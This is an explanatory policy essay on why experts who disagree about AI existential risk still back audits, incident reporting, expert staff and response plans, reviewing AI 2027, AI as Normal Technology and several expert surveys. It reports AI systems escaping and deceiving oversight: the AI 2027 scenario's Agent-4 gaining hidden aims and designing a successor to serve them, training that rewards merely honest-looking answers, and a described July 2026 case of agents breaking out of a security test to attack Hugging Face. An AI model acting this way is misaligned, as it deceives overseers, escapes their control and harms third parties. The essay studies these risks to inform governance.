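# Institutions, monitoring and response plans for advanced AI: why experts who disagree about existential risk support them, and what they would have to do

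## What the experts disagree about, and what they propose in common

Since about 2023, disagreement over how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become has been central to AI policy. Some researchers expect AI systems to surpass people at almost every kind of mental work within a decade or so, and fear that people could then lose control of them. Others expect AI to change society about as much, and about as slowly, as electricity did. Yet both groups ask governments and AI companies for much the same measures: expert staff in government, outside checks on developers, reports of accidents, plans for emergencies and coordination between countries.

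The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is software in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. The most serious claim about frontier AI is that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a worldwide tyranny with no way out but excludes any disaster from which civilisation recovers, however many people it kills. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, a commentary of September 2026, relies on this distinction. Its author doubts that AI will end humanity, but expects "crisis risks" such as waves of AI-assisted hacking and wants regulation for that reason alone.

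### The case that people may lose control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the first view. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. After about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, they wrote their forecast as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

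In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its models above all to do AI research, and most of what happens later follows from that choice. It leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. *AI 2027* tracks this process with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It reaches only 4 that March, although 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 have by then taken over the coding. By September, with 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, it is 50. *AI 2027* deliberately holds the multiplier down because experiments need computing power, and OpenBrain has a limited amount. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, which the scenario credits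 with about half of AI progress. The scenario therefore accepts that better software cannot remove every obstacle, but it assumes that the obstacles that matter are inside the company's own data centres.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff write down how a model should behave and train it to comply, but they cannot check whether the training worked. Although they can score finished tasks, they cannot tell an honest reply from one that merely looks honest, outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, so training reinforces whatever scores well. Agent-4 ends up with aims that differ from the written ones, which researchers call misalignment, and starts to design a successor that will serve its own aims. Staff notice suspicious but inconclusive test results while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario then splits into one ending where OpenBrain slows down and people stay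 in control, and another where the race continues.

They treat the dates as uncertain. When they published, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecast, and their medians were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen wrote with their best-known critics, gives their medians at the end of 2025 for AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can. These were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one like theirs gives people specific claims to examine, even if any particular claim is improbable. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against their view. It would be much stronger evidence if AI came to do most AI research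 and progress did not accelerate.

### The case for gradual change

The critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month, April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" is misleading. They claim that benefits and harms arrive when people put AI to use, and that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change.

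Narayanan's slide deck for the World Bank, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides a technology's path from laboratory to society into four stages. The first is a new method, such as large language models, and the second is a product, such as a code editor with AI in it. The third is early adoption, as when individuals make simple apps, and the fourth is adaptation, when ways of working change around the technology. For electricity, the last stage took decades. Electric dynamos had hardly any visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rebuilt their plants around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

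Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill people. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real wards. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had made.

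Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the alarmed view on loss of control. They think AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. But a capable system does large-scale harm only if it also acquires power, and they believe people can withhold power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are pessimistic about that, at least once AI is far beyond human ability, so they put more weight on giving systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on audits, narrow permissions, automatic cut-offs and human oversight. They also expect ordinary caution to filter out bad systems early. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, they expect its owner to switch it off long before anyone gives it a more important job.

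For these reasons the Knight First Amendment Institute essay classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observation settled whether it was on course to do so. They think nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation would remove the uncertainty.

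The paperclip argument works better for hospitals than for AI companies. In *AI 2027*, customers have used OpenBrain's earlier models for more than a year, but the trouble starts with Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally and trusts with its own research and cybersecurity. In a real case from July 2026 that also began inside a developer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a partial answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is true of a licence or a locked laboratory, but less obviously true of access rights that a company grants while racing a competitor. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies in that position would keep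 their limits in place.

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later, the columnist Ezra Klein said that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI know their models are on the brink of it, according to The Week's press round-up *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Both statements are judgments rather than measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a passage that the Asterisk essay quotes, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

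In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario that ran to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo has accepted. Each camp can therefore find support in this record on the subject it cares about most.

Many people hold neither position. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes a range of camps, with a "superintelligence camp" at the far end whose members might want a revolution in regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a midpoint between their view and *AI 2027* is coherent, and say that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. This is awkward for an official who has to plan for both possibilities.

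### How fast the technology is moving

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025). That is a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years, although a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR gave no more exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

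Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, lists that model at 167. The points have no everyday meaning, so the change in pace is more informative. Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

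Neither series settles the dispute, because both measure what models can do in tests, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how people use them. They point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but that this is little evidence of whether it can practise law. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That survey is now old, but one would still need to measure the gap between having a tool and relying on it.

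The speed of AI progress is a problem for public bodies on either view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's horizon, measured at a stricter 80% reliability, doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in the two years that a legislature can easily spend on one law. Narayanan and Kapoor call this mismatch the "pacing problem" and regard slow regulation as a problem even if AI adoption never speeds up. Their own theory helps to explain why, since organisations that need decades to absorb a technology are unlikely to learn quickly how to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology.

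### What institutions need, and what they have so far

Much of what the two camps recommend concerns institutional capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, access and equipment that let an organisation do its job. Institutional knowledge is what an organisation still knows how to do after individuals leave, because its records, methods and trained teams preserve it. A protocol is a procedure, agreed in advance, that sets out who does what, and by when, after a specified event.

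Airlines have both response protocols and institutional knowledge. If an aircraft goes missing, the airline's protocol already names who alerts the authorities, who secures the maintenance records and who opens a telephone line for relatives, with a time limit for each. Those steps are sensible because of institutional knowledge. Airlines changed their checklists and simulator training after earlier accidents, so the lessons stay in use after the crews who learned them have retired.

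Governments began to build something comparable for AI in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Seoul hosted a second summit in May 2024. At the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers turned away from existential risk because they thought more urgent risks deserved the time and money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts this shift with some approval. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that month. Its American counterpart became CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Alarm about existential risk had returned by then. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and a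 senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development. GZERO Media reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him and that President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing America's lead over China. It also suspects the companies of some self-interest, since talk of all-powerful models helps to sell shares.

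### Five jobs that both camps would give to institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor list several "no regret" policies, which they think would help however AI develops. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose no programme in *AI 2027*, and say that even its gentler ending is not a recommendation. But three of them endorsed many of the same policies in the joint essay, and their story is a fair illustration of what happens to a government that has neglected such policies.

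Both sides discuss technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of it. In the story, the American president asks how "alignment" works and whether the systems are safe, and has only OpenBrain's assurances to rely on.

Both camps also want inspection, meaning disclosure by developers and checks by outsiders. OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 model in-house and gives outside evaluators one week with a cheaper, weaker version before that version goes on sale.

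Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes a requirement to report "adverse events", as well as legal protection for whistleblowers. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of the warning signs about Agent-4 only because somebody leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*.

The experts also support planning responses in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They also ask for early warning systems, and intend to turn their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into one. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House asks a small group of officials in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 appears, to plan for an AI that escapes control. Nobody is sure what such a plan would contain beyond a way to shut down data centres.

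Coordination between countries is the last of the five proposals, and the two camps give the least detail about it. Narayanan and Kapoor list only "more international cooperation". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with AISI before deployment, but the promise covers only models released to outsiders, so the British government knows nothing about the more important models that OpenBrain keeps for internal use. China, which is losing the race, approaches American diplomats about arms control without success. The Federation of American Scientists raises a difficulty that applies on any forecast. A fairly small number of actors controlled earlier high-consequence technologies such as nuclear weapons, whereas AI spreads quickly among states, companies and private groups, which makes access to it much harder to control.

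## How far experts agree, in surveys and joint statements

The two camps have written down what they agree on. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop that Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. For two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years of AI and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a list of shared views from his conversations there and elsewhere. Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan then revised the draft until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025.

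This way of writing favours agreement, because the authors could soften or cut any sentence that one of them would not sign. But five of the six had published opposing positions seven months earlier, so they had something to lose by conceding too much.

### What the six authors signed

They think nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, and they expect systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests do not detect. They want more research, including on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, examine its internal workings and supervise systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. But they do not want anyone to rely on alignment as the last line of defence. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

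The two sides still disagree about how far to trust controls outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor trust them more than their co-authors Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who accept them for weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

All six say that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. This agreement covers only current AI. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen allow that people might one day hand important decisions to AI, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. They think the field is nowhere near that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain one of people's main jobs.

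The authors would require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures and to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would examine models regularly during training and again at the end of it. The authors also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for independent researchers, assurances that a company will not punish them for testing its models in good faith.

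The authors think governments need technical staff who can follow what the industry is doing. These staff would help test models, especially where national security is at stake, and would organise defences that AI companies cannot set up themselves. For example, if a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, somebody has to get hospitals to install the fixes.

The authors disagree about whether recursive self-improvement would lead to an explosion of capability, but they all think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They want companies to quickly release information about capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, their methods of control and any safety incidents. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks. They do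 not name an agency, a penalty or the size of company at which these duties would begin.

### The shared forecasts after a year

Before turning to policy, the six authors set out several forecasts they share. Most of these depend on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the essay's name for AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can. All six expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. All six thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, although Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". Those three pushed their median dates back by two to four years between April and November 2025.

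AI models are improving on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, faster than the authors forecast. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their 2025 models, and even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) put the best score by an AI model at 0.5%. Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that this model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed.

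Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the essay that such scores would not make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and a good example has since emerged. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat a few benchmarks as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

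The forecast about autonomy has held up less well. The authors expected that before strong AGI, AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview does not refute this, because it measures how long the tasks take humans. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the forecast. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. That April, Kokotajlo and Lifland, with a third forecaster, had already revisited the trend in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimating that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

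All six also expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the parts that still needed people would hold it back. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made these ratings. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This fits the forecast so far, but it is a weak test because most of the automation is only a few months old and would first affect unreleased models.

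Another forecast may already be wrong. The six authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and the authors may not have been thinking of mathematics, but it would still be unwise to base plans on this forecast.

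Most of the policies on the list still make sense after these changes. Audits, disclosure, whistleblower protection and expert staff are useful whether strong AGI arrives in 2029 or 2059, and the authors recommended them for "any possible future world". Faster progress makes them more urgent. The support for spreading AI through the economy is less secure, because it assumes that AI will stay a normal technology for some time. The agreement to rely on limits outside the model is also less secure, because for Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen it covers only weaker systems. They would consider the common list inadequate sooner if strong AGI arrived sooner.

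### Surveys of what developers should do

Six people can show that agreement is possible, but measuring how common it is requires surveys, most of which are now rather old.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023 for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A majority agreed with 49 of the 50. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. All but one respondent (98%) agreed with each of the statements on assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits. The average rating was 1.7 for reporting accidents and near misses and 1.6 for having a practised emergency plan.

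The bottom of the list is more informative because it shows where support weakened. Telling other companies before releasing a powerful model came last, averaging 0.4, while telling a government beforehand averaged 0.9. The statement that companies should treat internal use of a model much like a public release, and assess its risks first, averaged 1.0 and ranked 45th. That statement looks more important now than it may have in 2023, because an attack has since begun inside a developer's own tests.

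In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether such measures would work. The respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, elections, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias. Depending on the harm, 70–91% thought incident reporting and the sharing of security information would be effective. The ranges were 70–86% for risk assessments before release, 62–87% for outside audits and 66–75% for whistleblower protection. When respondents picked the ten measures they would combine, almost two thirds included outside audits.

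These figures are impressive partly because they do not depend on a belief in existential risk. A specialist in election interference and a specialist in pathogens both saw a use for incident reports. But Uuk and colleagues had asked respondents to imagine favourable conditions, in which the law demanded each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. Many countries still have to build the strong institutions this assumes, and the ratings don't measure how well an audit would work under a regulator with very few staff.

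*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed survey, run in September and October 2024. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a developer has to take extra precautions. The 166 participants came mainly from an expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and rated up to 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can distort how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08).

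### Whether sceptics agree as well

None of this shows what people who doubt the danger think. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents for their gender and type of employer in 2023, and also for their country in the thresholds survey. They did not group respondents by their views on how dangerous AI is, so the averages combine the answers of sceptics and alarmed researchers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured these beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning to rate nine statements taken from interviews with AI researchers. He found most of the respondents through papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

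Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

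The averages by profession follow the same pattern. On a 1-to-5 agreement scale, industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the claim that people overstate the risks, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But industry respondents also averaged 3.71 on the claim that researchers should be concerned. They rejected the idea that safety work often slows progress and wastes time more strongly than safety researchers did, averaging 1.86 against 2.14. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, so a handful of different answers could change that comparison.

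Field suggests that part of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. The least concerned respondents knew the least about the ideas behind the concern, such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. In his results, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew no more. (According to his abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with that figure.) Causation might also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read this literature than those who find the worry far-fetched.

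Field's survey is the best evidence here that people can doubt catastrophe and still support precautions. But it covers concern in general, and none of its nine statements mentions auditors, incident reports or government staff. Schuett et al. and Uuk et al. asked about such measures but did not compare sceptics' answers with those of alarmed respondents. The joint essay covers both catastrophic risk and specific measures, but it gives the views of only six people.

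### Who answered, and who chose the questions

The surveys reached quite different groups, and in all but the 2023 survey, most of the people invited did not take part.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Share of those invited | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% | Staff of AI companies (25 people) |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 303 | 76 | 25% | Academics (41%) |
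| Schuett and colleagues, thresholds, 2024 | 379 | 166 | 44% | Academics (26%) |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | Academics (66%) |

Even if everyone who did not answer the 2023 survey opposed outside audits, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still have supported them. On the same assumption, support for audits in the survey by Uuk and colleagues would fall to 22% at most. It is unlikely that all the non-respondents were opponents, but only the 2023 survey shows majority support among those invited regardless of what the non-respondents thought.

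The invitation list is a bigger problem for the 2023 survey. Schuett and colleagues say it was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, who have all written at length about extreme risks from AI, and eleven people from Google DeepMind. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is among them. Some sceptics may be among the 18 who stayed anonymous, but a survey of AGI safety specialists will mostly reach people who already consider the field important.

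The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators examine this survey. Both rated it highly. In The Unjournal's *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, one of them objects that safety-minded people may be over-represented, and that the statements capture "agreement in principle" without forcing anyone to weigh costs. The evaluator wonders whether respondents would still support outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The other evaluator points out that Schuett and colleagues had taken some of the statements from what AI companies were already doing or planning, so it is not surprising that company staff agreed with them. (Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, disclose a minor conflict of interest in this second evaluation.)

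Company staff agreed with the 50 statements more than anyone else. Their average score was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more, but the staff may also have been approving of what their own employers already did.

The Unjournal's reviewers also found the policy conclusions too strong. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest AI companies need to improve their risk management. Companies may well need to, but a survey of what experts think they should do cannot show whether they already do it.

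The later surveys are less independent than they look. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 proposed measures from 13 documents, including both of these surveys. Testing and auditing is the most common type, with 127 entries. Audits therefore repeatedly rank near the top partly because researchers have reused the same list. The MIT researchers warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is. Actions to align AI models with human goals, which the joint essay puts first among its policy points, hardly appear in their collection.

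### Agreement in general and in detail

Schuett and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the abstract wording of their survey statements had raised the level of agreement. The statements did not specify how or when companies should carry out a measure, so one respondent could read a statement as advice for that year and another as advice for just before AGI. The researchers called the vagueness "a feature, not a bug", because broad support helps identify which ideas are worth working out.

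In 2023, survey respondents supported pausing development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", with an average score of 1.6. In 2024, a different group responding to the thresholds survey gave an average of 0.50 to the idea that capability thresholds should determine a pause, with one of the widest spreads of opinion in the survey. They supported a pause more strongly where a company could not find adequate safeguards (0.83), and more strongly still where a model had crossed a "red line", meaning a capability that nobody should accept whatever the safeguards (1.27). A strict rule that a company may not release a system above a set level of risk averaged 0.00, mainly because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk.

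The drop from 1.6 to 0.50 suggests that "pause if it is dangerous" covers several policies, some much more popular than others. It doesn't show that experts changed their minds, because both the respondents and the wording were different.

Respondents in the thresholds survey agreed that accredited third parties should check whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.28). Support fell to 0.46 when the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors. Respondents also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and an auditor would need to know that before passing or failing anyone. Some of Uuk and colleagues' respondents worried that auditors have no standard evaluation methods yet.

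In two surveys, company staff were less supportive than other respondents of notifying public bodies about powerful models. In 2023, they gave 0.5 to notifying a government before releasing such a model, while academics gave it 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In the thresholds survey, private-sector respondents gave 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while other respondents gave 1.33, and this difference was statistically significant. Company staff are thus noticeably less supportive of a duty to inform than of testing their own models, although inspection and incident reporting both depend on such a duty.

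The questions in the thresholds survey were also leading. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that this may have implied that the answer is yes. Some participants used the comment boxes to question the idea. Participation also fell, from about 160 answers on the opening questions to about 113 on the closing ones, and people who dislike the premise of a long questionnaire are probably among the first to leave.

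### Agreement across borders

Most of these respondents live in the West. At least 88% of Uuk and colleagues' sample lived in the United States, the European Union or Britain. Of the respondents to the thresholds survey who gave a country, two thirds gave the United States, Britain, France or Canada. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what experts think in China, where many of the leading models are built.

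Newer studies have often used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts from many countries, a larger panel than in any of the surveys above. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study of European AI policy, has results that both camps could cite. At least half of the panel expected AI to bring significant changes and significant risks within two decades, but 36% expected the changes to be transformative, while 18% expected the risks to be extreme. Among the issues the panel considered important, it ranked regulation's threat to innovation last, which the researchers say may reflect whom they had chosen.

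No survey has yet compared the views of experts in the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one, which would ask experts in both countries what the risks are and how best to address each. The researchers proposing it expect many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, though they hope for unexpected common ground and think views will converge as the risks become more apparent. The Western surveys would suggest more agreement than this, but the researchers are also asking a harder question, which is what would have to be true before development could safely continue under an international agreement.

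Chinese and Western researchers have agreed on a research agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments, so the final text records what participants could accept, not the result of a vote. It gives priority to shared incident reporting, agreed risk thresholds and secure ways for outsiders to test models. It also has a separate chapter on society's resilience, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

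The participants agreed on what scientists should study but deliberately took no position on what companies should be required to do or who should enforce it. They also did not claim that research would be enough. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will use those methods.

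## Why people with different estimates of the danger can back the same measures

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can still have good reasons to pay for outside audits. Surveys can show that experts support audits, but not what those reasons are. There are several, and none requires experts to agree first on how likely a catastrophe is. Each reason supports some measures better than others, so the reasons also help predict which measures experts will disagree about.

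### What a warning is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better off people expect to be if they learn it before deciding. Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. Further measurements of the asteroid YR4 were valuable because a confirmed collision course would have been a reason to deflect it or move people out of the way.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI system's failure would cost 100. A precaution, such as holding a model back until it has better safeguards, costs 2 and prevents 80% of the loss. Monitoring costs 0.05. It raises an alarm before 70% of failures, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where no failure is coming. People who choose monitoring take the precaution only after an alarm. A sceptic puts the probability of failure at 0.5%, and a worried observer puts it at 20%.

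| Choice | Expected cost for the sceptic | Expected cost for the worried observer |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 20 |
| Always take the precaution | 2.10 | 6 |
| Monitor, and take the precaution after an alarm | 0.38 | 9.21 |

The sceptic's 0.38 has three parts. Monitoring adds 0.05, and precautions after false alarms add about 0.10 on average. A failure brings a loss of 22 if an alarm came first (2 for the precaution and 20 for the remaining loss) and 100 if it did not, which averages 45.4. At a 0.5% chance of failure, that adds about 0.23.

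The precaution is worth taking when the probability of failure is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of the 80 it saves is 2, which is its price. The sceptic's estimate starts well below that level but should rise to about 6.6% after an alarm, so the alarm changes the decision. If no alarm comes, the worried observer's estimate should fall from 20% to about 7%. That is still high enough to justify the precaution, so it is a mistake for the worried observer to wait for an alarm.

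The worried observer and the sceptic both prefer monitoring to doing nothing, so they can both support it when those are the only choices. The worried observer would still prefer a permanent precaution unless monitoring caught more than about 91% of failures. The sceptic gains from monitoring only if it catches at least about 38% of failures. Someone who believes that safety tests miss most dangers therefore has a consistent reason not to fund them.

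Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on catastrophic AI risk. Car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but AI forecasters have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs are just as uncertain, since a restriction might increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. How bad extinction would be also depends on a person's moral views, which can change which option is best. If a failure in the example cost 10,000 instead of 100, even the sceptic would do best by always taking the precaution, at an expected cost of about 12, compared with 22 for monitoring.

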